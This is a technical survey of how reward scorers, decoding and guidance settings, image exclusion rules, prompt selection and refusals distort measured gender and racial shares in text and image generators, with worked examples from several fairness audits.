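| Scorer | Gap, men minus women | Estimated share of men, best of 4 | Estimated share of men, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 65% | 75% |
| CLIP | −0.07 | 48% | 47% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 47% | 46% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 47% | 45% |

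By this estimate, HPSv2.0 would make a balanced generator's output look strongly male, while its successor would make it look slightly female. An audit that names the scorer only as "HPS" therefore omits the version, which readers need to interpret the measured skew.

The averages also hide differences between groups. PickScore's gap was −0.35 for Latino people and +0.15 for Indian people, so its overall gap is small partly because positive and negative gaps cancel out. The estimates would be too low if scores were standardised across prompts, because best-of-N compares images for a single prompt, and those scores vary less than scores across prompts.

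### From preference data to fine-tuned models

HPSv2.0 and PickScore both started from CLIP, so their different gaps must come from later training. Cai and colleagues looked for the source in the training data, in which people had chosen the better of two images for a caption. Where one image showed a man and the other a woman, annotators in HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.0, favoured men for 18 of 26 actions. In Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, annotators favoured women for 11 of 18 actions.

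The evidence is weak when counted this way. If each action were equally likely to favour either gender, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time. White people also accounted for 43% of the ethnicity preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but this could be because more of the candidate images showed White people.

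Cai and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled experiment. They built 2.94 million pairs of images that matched in action and ethnicity but differed in gender, then trained one reward model on labels that always preferred the man and another on labels that always preferred the woman. They fine-tuned the same video generator with these two models and three existing scorers, and gave it prompts that specified an ethnicity but no gender.

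| Scorer used for fine-tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Share of men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

Each scorer moved the videos in the direction of its gap, but the size of the gap poorly predicted the size of the change. HPSv2.1, with a gap of only −0.10, lowered the share of men by 29 percentage points, slightly more than the model trained to prefer women did. In best-of-16, the same gap would lower a balanced generator's share of men by about four points. Fine-tuning depends on how a score responds to small changes in the picture, which a difference between two group averages may not capture.

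Because the generator started at 90% men, a scorer's preference for women brought it closer to equal shares.

### Attractive faces and leaderboards

A scorer can also favour a group indirectly, by rewarding a trait that it associates with that group. Attractiveness was one such trait in a study by Mannering and colleagues. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Of the two real faces in each set, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher. The effect was smaller when they ranked the faces on "image fidelity/quality" than on "aesthetic preference", but it was still present. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

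Preference models showed the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, producing 16,000 images. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and two other preference models. For ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30. The editing tool may have changed other features along with attractiveness. However, HPSv3, a later version of HPS, also scored more attractive faces higher in two collections of real photographs, with a correlation of 0.35 in each.

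When Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned a face generator with PickScore, the faces became younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White. By contrast, optimising occupation images with ImageReward turned many women into men. Whether optimisation favours women or men therefore depends on the scorer and the prompt.

These preferences can also affect which generator a developer considers best. Public leaderboards often use Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins in pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Mannering and colleagues simulated a contest between attractive generated faces and less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning roughly two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by about 12 points. The two results aren't directly comparable because the attractiveness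 difference was much smaller in the second contest. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable to distortion, not as an estimate of how much real ones are distorted.

Automatic evaluation can reward demographic skew more directly. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) tested CLIPScore, a metric based on CLIP. In the same set of medical images, images of men scored 0.02 higher than images of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that drew only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one, so a developer who chose between generators by this score alone could pick the more skewed one.

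### Could the gaps reflect image quality?

One possible defence of these scorers is that the generator produces worse images of some groups. A generator trained on few photographs of a group may draw its members with more distorted faces or poorer lighting, and a good scorer should give those images lower scores.

Matched images weaken this reply because they keep the scene and pose roughly constant. They can't rule it out, because the software that made many of them may have rendered one group better than another. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that earrings, facial hair and small background details also vary within a set. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) found CLIP accurate enough to detect generated people of the wrong gender. Removing those images would still leave differences in sharpness or lighting.

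Changing the prompt while keeping the images fixed is a stronger test. In *Bias Begets Bias*, the same pictures of men scored higher than the women's for "doctor" and lower for "nurse", so picture quality can't explain the reversal. VQAScore's reversal between positive and negative descriptions is hard to attribute to quality for the same reason. But HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest whatever the prompt, which would also happen if the pictures of White people were better. For those two scorers, matched images alone can't separate a racial preference from a difference in quality.

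Human quality ratings wouldn't settle the question either, because participants in the attractiveness study favoured attractive faces even when asked to judge fidelity.

An audit of group shares counts the shift whatever its cause, because by the selection identity a lower selection rate reduces a group's share even if its images really are worse. The remedy depends on the cause. If the images are worse, the developer needs to improve the generator, but a better generator won't close the gap if the scorer underrates equally good images.

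## Decoding and guidance settings that shift group shares

Sampler settings change the probabilities that produce each output, whereas rankings and filters choose among finished outputs. An auditor who counts every output can therefore still measure a group share that differs from the one the model's unmodified probabilities would produce. This is why the definition of a full random sample includes the settings.

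### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

Ancestral or plain sampling draws each token directly from the language model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains that this is the only rule that draws texts exactly as the model's own probabilities dictate. Its weakness is the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which together often hold a few percent of the probability. If they hold 3%, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly include at least one implausible token, and every later token depends on it. Most chat systems therefore use one or more of these rules instead:

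- Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower values favour the likelier tokens.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, as the first section described.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It keeps few tokens when the model is confident and many when it isn't.
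- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

Suppose a model's next token can only be "he" or "she". Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 2.25 and changes the split to about 69/31.

| Model's own split | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | Greedy |
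|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 69/31 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 100/0 |
| 80/20 | 94/6 | 80/20 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| 95/5 | 99.7/0.3 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

Temperature and top-p shift group shares more together than either does alone. With both applied, any split of 75/25 or wider becomes 100/0, because the temperature widens it to at least 90/10 and top-p then drops the less likely option. Top-k sampling has no effect on a choice between two tokens unless k is 1, which is greedy decoding.

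Under the selection identity, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to selecting the leading group at 1.5 times the other group's rate when the split is 60/40, and at 4 times when it is 80/20. A low temperature favors whichever group already leads, unlike a scorer that prefers men, which favors them even when they are behind.

Low temperature can reverse a majority if the text reveals gender through a name. Suppose 60% of a model's characters are women, divided equally among six names, and 40% are men who all have the same name. At a temperature of 0.5, the six female names have a combined weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 and the male name has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16. Men now make up 73% of the characters, and under greedy decoding they make up all of them.

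Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic study of these settings in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-Neo prompts that named a group and measured how often the text was negative about it, so their results aren't group shares. As they raised GPT-2's temperature, the proportion of negative texts rose from 26.6% to 32.9% for men and from 15.6% to 28.1% for women, which shrank the gap from 11 points to about 5. In some comparisons, changing k or p switched which group had the better score. The models are old, but temperature and truncation use the same arithmetic in newer ones.

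### Effects that a pooled share hides

Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B for short stories about people in 60 occupations, using three prompts for each. Women were the main characters in 78.6% of the stories at a temperature of 1, 79.3% at 0.7, 80.5% at 0.5 with top-p 0.9, and 81.7% under greedy decoding.

These four numbers don't show how much decoding changes the results for individual prompts. Greedy decoding gives one fixed story per prompt, so each prompt's share of women can only be 0% or 100%. The pooled share barely moved because the changes for different prompts largely cancelled out. Suppose a model writes about a woman 90% of the time for eight prompts and 40% of the time for two, for a pooled share of 80%. Greedy decoding then gives a woman for the first eight prompts and a man for the other two. The pooled share is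 still 80%, but the average parity gap per prompt rises from 34 points to 50.

Greedy decoding also makes repeated draws redundant. Twenty stories from one prompt are identical, so the intraclass correlation is 1 and only the number of prompts counts towards the sample size.

### Occupations with only one gender

The same uncertainty about settings affects one of the largest audits of generated text. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.5 million fictional profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. Each request named an occupation and asked for fields such as name, age, gender and ethnicity. The paper reports generating 10,000 profiles per occupation with each of GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 with DeepSeek V3.1, which adds up to about 1.27 million, less than the stated total. At these sample sizes, sampling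 noise is at most half a percentage point for the first three models and 1.6 points for DeepSeek.

The share of profiles with the most common gender was calculated for each occupation. The table's last column gives the share in the most common of four racial and ethnic groups.

| Model | Median share of the most common gender | Occupations above 90% | Median share of the most common race |
|---|---|---|---|
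| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | – | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | – | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 31 of 41 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 20 of 41 | 62% |

In a typical occupation, every DeepSeek or Mistral profile had the same gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the profiles was the opposite of the workforce's, and 20 of those 27 overrepresented women. Women are 23% of American chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. Gemini's engineers were 78% women, compared with 15% in the workforce.

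The concentration could come from the model's probabilities or from the sampler. Van der Linden and colleagues used each provider's default temperature and didn't vary it, but the same stated temperature can have different effects across providers. According to the model card for an earlier version of DeepSeek's model, *deepseek v3 0324*, the company's API converts a requested temperature of 1.0 to 0.3. If V3.1 had the same conversion, a 90/10 preference on a single token would become about 99.93/0.07, and a thousand profiles would all have the same gender about half the time. The 100% median is therefore compatible with a model whose own split is 90/10.

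Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* lists a default temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64. If the audited Gemini model had similar settings, its profiles were closer to plain sampling than DeepSeek's, which may partly explain why they varied more. The order of the models in the table may therefore partly reflect their providers' settings.

The reversed majorities are harder to attribute to the sampler. When a model chooses directly between "male" and "female", lowering the temperature can't change which is more likely. It could reverse the majority if the model picks a name first, as in the earlier example, and the request did list the name before the gender. But a temperature of 1.0 with light truncation is unlikely to turn 15% women engineers into 78%, so that shift probably comes from the model.

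There is also evidence that a model's own probabilities can favor a narrow range of outputs, so a higher temperature may not restore much variety. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) had the language model Phi-3 answer 193 survey questions as a member of various demographic groups. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average variance of its answers only from 0.068 to 0.078, and they remained less varied than people's answers. The study measured opinions rather than group shares.

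An auditor could separate the two causes by regenerating the profiles for some occupations at an actual temperature of 1 with no truncation, or by reading the token probabilities directly. This is no longer possible for some models in the audit because providers have retired those versions.

### Diffusion language models and the order of writing

Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces an ordinary language model's own distribution, but it may not do so for a diffusion language model. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order. At each step, the model computes token probabilities for every blank position, and the sampler draws a candidate token for each. The sampler permanently keeps some candidates and discards the rest, then draws new ones for the remaining blanks at the next step.

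The rule for choosing which candidates to commit can favour the majority. LLaDA, one of the two main models Che and colleagues study, by default commits the candidates with the highest probabilities. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, a drawn "he" scores 0.6 and a drawn "she" 0.4. The "she" is therefore more likely to lose to candidates at other positions, in which case the sampler later draws again for that blank. Che and colleagues call this peeking, because whether a token is kept depends on which token was drawn.

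A rule that doesn't use the sampled token scores each position by its highest token probability, so the position above would score 0.6 whichever token was drawn. In one step that Che and colleagues recorded, a position where "She" was drawn ranked 25th of 28 under the rule that uses the sampled token and 3rd under the rule that doesn't.

Their commit-tilt lemma gives the size of the effect. Let q(v) be the probability of drawing token v at the position that decides the character's gender, and a_t(v) the probability that the sampler commits v at step t if it draws it. S_t is the probability that the position is still blank at step t. Then:

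odds of v to w = [q(v) / q(w)] × Γ, where Γ = Σ S_t · a_t(v) / Σ S_t · a_t(w)

The sampler writes v at step t if the position is still blank, the draw is v, and the rule commits it, which has probability S_t · q(v) · a_t(v). Summing this over all steps gives the total probability of v, and dividing by the same sum for w gives the result. The result has the same form as the selection identity, with commit rates as the selection rates. Without peeking, a_t is the same for both tokens, so Γ is 1. With peeking, Γ is at least 1 when v is the more probable token.

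Che and colleagues estimated Γ at 2.3 for LLaDA, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.9. A tilt of that size lowers a 40% option to 22%. The lemma assumes that the probabilities at one position don't depend on the words already committed elsewhere, but in real stories they do.

### From the model's belief to its stories

To measure the effect on whole stories, Che and colleagues needed the female share LLaDA would produce without distortion. They ran the model once on a blank text, found the early position most likely to hold a gendered pronoun, and calculated the female share of the pronoun probability there, which they call the model's belief. To check this measure, they generated 120 stories for each of 60 prompts with settings that should reproduce the model's own distribution. The beliefs and the female shares in those stories had a rank correlation of 0.97.

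They then compared beliefs with ordinary stories about 60 occupations, at a temperature of 0.5 with top-p 0.9, by fitting:

log-odds of a woman in the stories = α + β × log-odds of a woman in the belief

A slope β of 1 means the stories follow the belief, and a higher slope means they exaggerate it. LLaDA's default rule had a slope of 1.80, but the rule without peeking had a slope of 1.53 at these settings, so peeking added only about 0.28 (interval 0.08 to 0.51). Most of the exaggeration came from other settings, such as the low temperature.

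Peeking makes more difference at higher temperatures. The table gives the slopes without top-p truncation.

| Temperature | Peeking | No peeking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 |

Raising the temperature to get more varied characters will therefore change little under LLaDA's default rule. Without peeking, the slope falls, but the text also deteriorates. At a temperature of 1.0, 87% of outputs contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean script, although the prompts were in English.

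In the most striking example, LLaDA put the probability that a manager is a woman at 66%, but only 21% of its stories about managers had a female main character. With about 60 stories per occupation, the standard error would be around five points, so chance can't explain the difference. This case is extreme, since the fitted curve predicts about 60% women at that probability.

Peeking alone can't explain the manager result either, because it should raise a 66% belief. The more likely cause is the order in which the sampler fills positions. By default, LLaDA starts with the positions where it is most confident, and those early words tend to suggest a man, so the text has often determined the character's gender before the sampler chooses the first pronoun. For prompts with a belief between 40% and 60%, the share of women in the stories was about 14 percentage points below parity with or without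 peeking, but not when the sampler filled positions in random order.

Che and colleagues tested this explanation by stopping stories just before the first gendered word and then generating the rest of every story in random order. Among the prompts with balanced beliefs, 69% of stories had a male main character when the early words were generated in confident-first order, compared with 49% when they were generated in random order. The 95% interval for the difference was 7 to 29 percentage points.

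The order of writing also explains why the lemma's example overstates the effect of peeking on complete stories. For a belief of 40%, the fitted curves predict about 18% women with peeking and 19% without it, a much smaller difference than the example's 22% versus 40%.

Committing several tokens per step makes a diffusion language model generate faster, but it can also change the measured group shares. In LLaDA's stories from prompts with balanced beliefs, the male share rose from 55% with one token per step to 80% with four. An audit of a diffusion language model therefore needs to state the temperature, the commit rule, the order and the number of tokens per step.

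The fix that Che and colleagues propose, Fork-First Sampling, settles the character's gender before the sampler writes anything else:

1. Run the model once on the blank text and read its belief.
2. Draw a gender at random, using either the belief or a chosen target such as 50/50.
3. Write the matching pronoun at the early position most likely to hold a subject pronoun.
4. Let the usual sampler fill in the rest.

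When Fork-First Sampling drew the character's gender according to the model's belief, LLaDA's slope fell to 1.04. With a 50/50 target, the overall share of women was within 0.6 points of the target for LLaDA and 1.4 points for Dream, the other main model, and at least 98% of the stories kept the assigned gender. Stating the gender in the prompt also met the target, but it lowered fluency and raised the proportion of stories that treated the character's gender as unusual from 0.3% to about 3%. Fork-First Sampling works only when a single token, such as a pronoun, can determine the group, so it doesn't cover names that take several tokens. Most of the tests also treated gender as binary.

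### The guidance scale in image models

The guidance scale has a similar effect in image generation. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in a partly finished image x. With the usual method, classifier-free guidance, it makes one prediction with the prompt y and another with an empty prompt ∅, then combines them:

guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + w · [ε(x, y) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the empty-prompt term cancels out, leaving only the prediction for y. A larger w exaggerates the difference between the prediction for y and the one for the empty prompt, which can reduce diversity and change which groups appear, as *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. Other sampler settings can also affect bias in image models, according to *How I Met Your Bias* (2025).

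In terms of probabilities, guidance aims to draw images in proportion to p(x) · f(x)^w, where f(x) measures how strongly image x suggests the prompt, as judged by the model itself. Guidance therefore resembles a soft filter that becomes stricter as w rises. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* derives the effect on two groups, A and B:

odds at scale w = odds at scale 0 × E[f^w for A] / E[f^w for B]

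Suppose a model's pictures of men always suggest "doctor" 1.2 times as strongly as its pictures of women, and half of the doctors it draws are men at a guidance scale of w = 1. At w = 5, the odds that a doctor is a man would rise by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, so 67% of the doctors would be men. At w = 7.5, 77% would be men.

The group shares stay constant at every scale if f has the same distribution in both groups, but equal averages aren't enough. Suppose f is always 1 for group A and is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability for group B. Both groups average 1, but at w = 5 the average of f^w is 1 for A and 3.8 for B. Guidance therefore strongly favours B because its values are more spread out, as a strict ranking would.

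This condition guarantees constant shares only in guidance's target distribution. Real samplers don't reproduce that distribution exactly, and the proof for actual outputs covers only a simplified case with normally distributed data.

### Model bias and guidance bias

*Stay Fair!* also splits a group's total deviation from its target share into two parts:

total bias = (share at w − share at reference scale) + (share at reference scale − target share)

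Guidance bias is the change in a group's share between the reference scale and the user's scale, and model bias is the gap between the share at the reference scale and the target. If a model draws 40% women at the reference scale and 25% at the user's scale, with a target of 50%, its guidance bias is −15 percentage points and its model bias is −10. For an ordinary model, the reference is w = 1, where guidance is off. For a model that developers have already debiased, the reference is the scale they used for debiasing. The split depends on this choice, and model bias measured at a reference scale of 7.5 already includes some effect of guidance.

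To reduce guidance bias, the paper replaces the empty prompt with one shifted slightly towards a group, such as men. It searches for the shift that makes group shares at the lowest and highest guidance scales as similar as possible. The test covered 33 occupations at five guidance scales, with 100 images per occupation and scale for each of three seeds. The range for each occupation is its highest share of women across the five scales minus its lowest.

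After the correction, the average range for the image model FLUX.2 over guidance scales from 1 to 5 fell from 15.9 points to 8.4. The largest parity gap at any scale, averaged over occupations, fell from 44.3 points to 36.0. Most of the skew remained, since a 36-point gap is still an 86/14 split.

The remaining range of 8.4 points may be mostly sampling noise. Like other unsigned scores, a range averages above zero by chance alone. If a model had an 85% chance of drawing a man at every guidance scale, five independent sets of 100 images would have an average range of about 8 points. Using the same starting noise at every scale would probably lower that figure. Either way, sampling noise inflates the smaller range more, so the true reduction in guidance bias is probably larger than the measured one.

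Debiasing a model at one guidance scale doesn't keep it balanced at others. After developers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for balance at a scale of 7.5, the share of women in its images still varied by 19.3 points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, so an audit at the default scale alone can miss much of the problem. The adjusted empty prompt reduced this variation to 9.4 points.

Guidance also affects the two genders differently. In a further test with 25 occupations and four prompt wordings, raising the scale in FLUX.2 increased men's share in 96% of the cases where most real workers are men, but increased women's share in only 40% of the cases where most are women. This is probably because the model draws mostly women for an empty prompt, and guidance moves the image away from the empty-prompt prediction and so towards men. More guidance increased women's share only if the prompt's images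 were already about 63% women at the lowest scale. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, that threshold fell to 50%, which is good evidence for this explanation.

With more than two groups, the direction of the shift is harder to predict. In Stable Diffusion 3, raising the guidance scale increased the largest racial group's share for authors but reduced it for singers and scientists. For photographers, two groups gained share.

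## Which prompts and images get counted

Even with fixed settings and no ranking, auditors rarely count every output. Some images don't show a person clearly, some prompts yield too few usable images, and some requests return no image at all. If these losses affect one group more than others, they change the group shares just as ranking does.

### Unclear images and mixed groups

Girrbach and colleagues generated 3,217,000 images but analysed only 2,293,295 (71%). They detected the people in each image and had a vision-language model label each person as female, male or unclear. They then dropped images with no people, images in which everyone was labelled unclear, and images with at least one man and one woman.

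Girrbach and colleagues required at least 100 usable images out of 200 for each prompt and model, which excluded many more prompts on some topics than on others. For every model, at least 570 of the 575 occupation prompts met this minimum. Of the 500 prompts that paired a person with an object, 476 met it for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but only 395 for Flux, so the two models' averages for objects cover different prompts. The correlations between models avoid this problem because they use only prompts that met the minimum for all five models.

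Dropping images that show both women and men can exaggerate skew. Suppose every image for a prompt shows two people, and each has a 40% chance of being a woman, independently of the other. Then 16% of the images show two women, 36% show two men and 48% show one of each. Without the mixed images, the share of women is 16/52, or 31%. Dropping them squares the odds, just as a temperature of 0.5 does for a single token. With three people per image, it cubes the odds, and the share falls to 23%. The effect is smaller if a model tends to draw people of the same gender together.

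Another 302,829 images showed people but no clear gender. In a sample of these, Girrbach and colleagues found figures that were small, blurred or hidden by shade or clothing, along with body parts, infants and non-human creatures. They found no sign that the labeller had dropped people who looked non-binary, but clothing could easily hide one gender more often than the other.

Suppose a model draws 100 women and 100 men as welders, and more of the men wear masks. If gender is unclear in 20 of the images of women and 60 of the images of men, 80 women and 40 men remain, and the measured share of women is 67%. Keeping 80% of the women but only 40% of the men doubles the odds of women to men. The remaining 120 images pass the 100-image minimum, and the 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 74% excludes the true share of 50%.

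### Best-case and worst-case bounds

An auditor can calculate how far the unclear images could move the result. With f images of women, m of men and u of people whose gender is unclear, the share of women must lie between:

f / (f + m + u) and (f + u) / (f + m + u)

The lower bound counts all unclear people as men, and the upper bound counts them all as women. For the welders, the bounds are 80/200 and 160/200, or 40% and 80%. Images with no people don't count towards u because they show no one to assign to a group.

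These bounds don't narrow as the sample grows, because their width is the proportion of unclear images. A prompt with 70 women, 30 men and 100 unclear people meets both the 100-image minimum and the study's 70% threshold for "female-dominated", but its true share of women could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, even before sampling noise. Most prompts should have narrower bounds, since about 9% of all generated images were unclear.

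An auditor can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the selection rates differ. If neither gender's welders were more than 1.5 times as likely as the other's to have a clear label, the true odds lie between 2/1.5 and 2 × 1.5, which puts the share of women between 57% and 75%. In this example, the assumption is wrong and the range misses the true value, so the auditor needs a reason for the limit, such as human labels for a sample of the dropped images.

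Two human annotators couldn't assign a single gender to 12.48% of the 6,000 images they labeled for *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Some of these images showed several people or none. The full set came from three models, with 20 images per prompt from each model.

Automatic filters can discard far more images. One CLIP-based detector in the same study dropped any image whose gender it labeled with less than 90% confidence. It discarded 80.9% of the images that humans had found clear, and overestimated one model's bias by 26.95%. The smaller sample alone may account for part of that error. The bias score was the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by their total and averaged over prompts. If the filter left three or four images per prompt, a balanced model's average score would rise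 from about 19% to between 38% and 50%.

Lyu and colleagues got closer to the human result by using face and person detectors to remove unsuitable images, then using CLIP only to label the rest. Their bias scores differed from the human ones by 0.47% to 1.23%.

Other studies use different rules for excluding images or faces. Luo and colleagues rerun their labelling model when it returns "unknown" and discard the image only if it keeps failing. Retrying keeps more images, but some of the new labels may be guesses. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* counts a face as an abstention if the classifier assigns it to a category that the study doesn't use, such as Middle Eastern or Latino. This rule excludes faces partly because of their apparent race.

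### Prompts chosen for their first results

Auditors can also select prompts by looking at the images a model generates for them. *IMPLICIT-Bench*, the benchmark of stereotyped defaults from the section on sampling noise, began with 4,705 candidate stereotypes from two collections of sentence pairs. Each candidate has a neutral prompt, a prompt that names the stereotyped group, and a prompt that names the opposite group, all for the same scene. In one example, the prompts ask for a person, a Black person, and a White person sprinting on a track.

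The researchers generated three images per prompt with the image model Qwen-Image, using a different seed for each. Two vision-language models then rated how strongly each image showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. With s_n, s_s and s_a as the ratings of the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype images, the lean is:

lean = |s_n − s_a| − |s_n − s_s|

A positive lean means the neutral image is closer to the stereotype. If the ratings are 4, 5 and 1, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2. The researchers kept a candidate if either rater gave it a positive average lean over the three seeds, which left 1,831. Requiring both raters to agree would have left 978.

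The choice of scenes strongly affects the benchmark's main result. Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of the neutral images and its opposite in 5%, but the scenes were chosen because Qwen-Image tended toward the stereotype in them. As the paper acknowledges, these scenes aren't a random sample of prompts.

Selection also reversed which of two models had the higher average stereotype rating for neutral images. Across all 4,705 candidates, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 1.86 and Qwen-Image averaged 1.62. Among the kept candidates, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 3.15 and Qwen-Image averaged 3.39. Choosing prompts by one model's results makes that model look worse than a model whose results weren't used.

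The measured skew also depends on how unclear images are counted. A second judge, GPT-5.4, found the stereotype in only 37% of neutral images, mainly because it labeled 60% of them "neither". Without the "neither" labels, the stereotype accounts for about 91% of the remaining images under both judges.

### Regression to the mean

To check whether the leans would last, the researchers randomly drew 300 kept and 300 rejected candidates and generated new images with three new seeds. The table gives one rater's results for the 299 candidates in each group with complete images.

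| Candidates | Measure | Images used for selection | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Lean towards the stereotype | 86.6% | 61.2% |
| Rejected | Lean towards the stereotype | 0% | 8.7% |
| Kept | Average lean | +1.73 | +1.20 |
| Rejected | Average lean | −2.54 | −1.61 |

The first figure is below 100% because the other rater's score was enough to keep a candidate.

Both averages moved towards the middle, which is regression to the mean. Each measured lean combines a lasting tendency with chance variation from the seeds. Candidates whose seeds happened to raise their measured lean were more likely to pass, so chance had raised the kept group's average and lowered the rejected group's. With new seeds, the chance variation averages zero in both groups.

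Selection still worked reasonably well. If the rates in the samples hold for all 4,705 candidates, about 29% would lean towards the stereotype on new seeds, and the benchmark would contain roughly four-fifths of those.

The amount of regression depends on how reliable the measurements are. The correlation of 0.62 between single seeds means that about 62% of the variation between candidates is lasting and 38% is luck. Averaging k seeds divides the luck by k, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

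reliability of k seeds = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.62 and k = 3 seeds, the Spearman-Brown reliability, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), is 1.86/2.24, or 0.83, as *IMPLICIT-Bench* reports. Raising it to 0.95 would take 12 seeds.

If reliability is 0.83, a candidate's distance from the overall average should shrink to about 83% of its original size on new seeds. The gap between the kept and rejected groups fell from 4.27 to 2.81, which is 66% of its original size, so the leans used for selection probably had a reliability below 0.83.

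An auditor can avoid this error by selecting prompts with one set of seeds and measuring skew with another. One of the benchmark's findings passed such a test. When all three neutral images showed the stereotype, explicit requests for it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 54% for requests for the opposite. The gap was 46 points with new seeds, up from 44.

### Refused requests

Prompts that a model refuses drop out of an audit. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the neutral requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 refused 44.0% of requests about race, 29.9% about religion and 19.0% about professions. One refused prompt was "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order."

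Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average stereotype rating of four models, at 3.16 on the images it returned, compared with 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3, 3.39 for Qwen-Image and 3.49 for GPT Image 2. Its average would have been 2.49 if every missing image had been rated 0, and 3.55, the highest of the four, if every one had been rated 5. We therefore can't tell from the published average where the model would rank if it had returned every image.

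Comparing models only on prompts they all answered removes the mismatch. On 297 scenes for which all four models returned at least one image, Nano Banana 2's average was 2.87 and Stable Diffusion 3's was 3.11, so the gap grew from 0.06 to 0.24. Refusals explain only part of that change, because the smaller set also has a different mix of topics. A shared set also leaves out the sensitive prompts that one model refused, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most.

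Refusals could change group shares within a prompt as well. Nano Banana 2 refused 245 scenes on all three seeds, which accounts for 735 of the 1,165 missing images. The other 430 came from prompts that sometimes succeeded. If a safety filter blocks finished images of one group more often than others, the remaining images will underrepresent that group. The published counts don't show whether this happened or whether a check on the prompt gave inconsistent results.

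*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "censorship bias" for filters that suppress or alter content for certain identities. By that definition, unequal refusal rates are a form of bias even if the remaining images are balanced.

### Scoring a model on its worst prompts

In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give extra weight to the prompts on which a model does worst, instead of dropping difficult ones. They tested eight image models with 300 neutral prompts and 450 prompts containing one of nine descriptions, such as "aggressive", "poor" or "successful", or a paraphrase of one. For each description, they calculated the entropy of the gender, age and race shares, divided each entropy by its maximum and took the geometric mean of the three. The result runs from 0, when at least one attribute never varies, to 1, when all groups appear equally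 often.

A model's worst-case score is the 10th percentile of its nine results. The final score is the geometric mean of the worst-case score and a similar diversity score for the neutral prompts.

An audit that uses only neutral prompts can miss a low worst-case score. SDXL had the highest diversity of the eight models on neutral prompts, at 0.82, but the second-lowest worst-case score, at 0.29.

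With only nine results, though, the 10th percentile is one-fifth of the lowest plus four-fifths of the second lowest. SDXL's two lowest scores were 0.259 for "successful" and 0.293 for "aggressive", which gives 0.287. Its other seven results could have been much higher without changing that figure.

Choosing the lowest of several noisy results makes the worst case look worse than it is. A result can be low because of a true lack of diversity or an unlucky sample, and taking the minimum favours results with both. If all nine descriptions have a true score of 0.40 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, the 10th percentile will average about 0.37. The exaggeration is smaller when the true scores are far apart, because luck then has less influence on which description comes last. Entropy's downward bias in small samples adds to the error.

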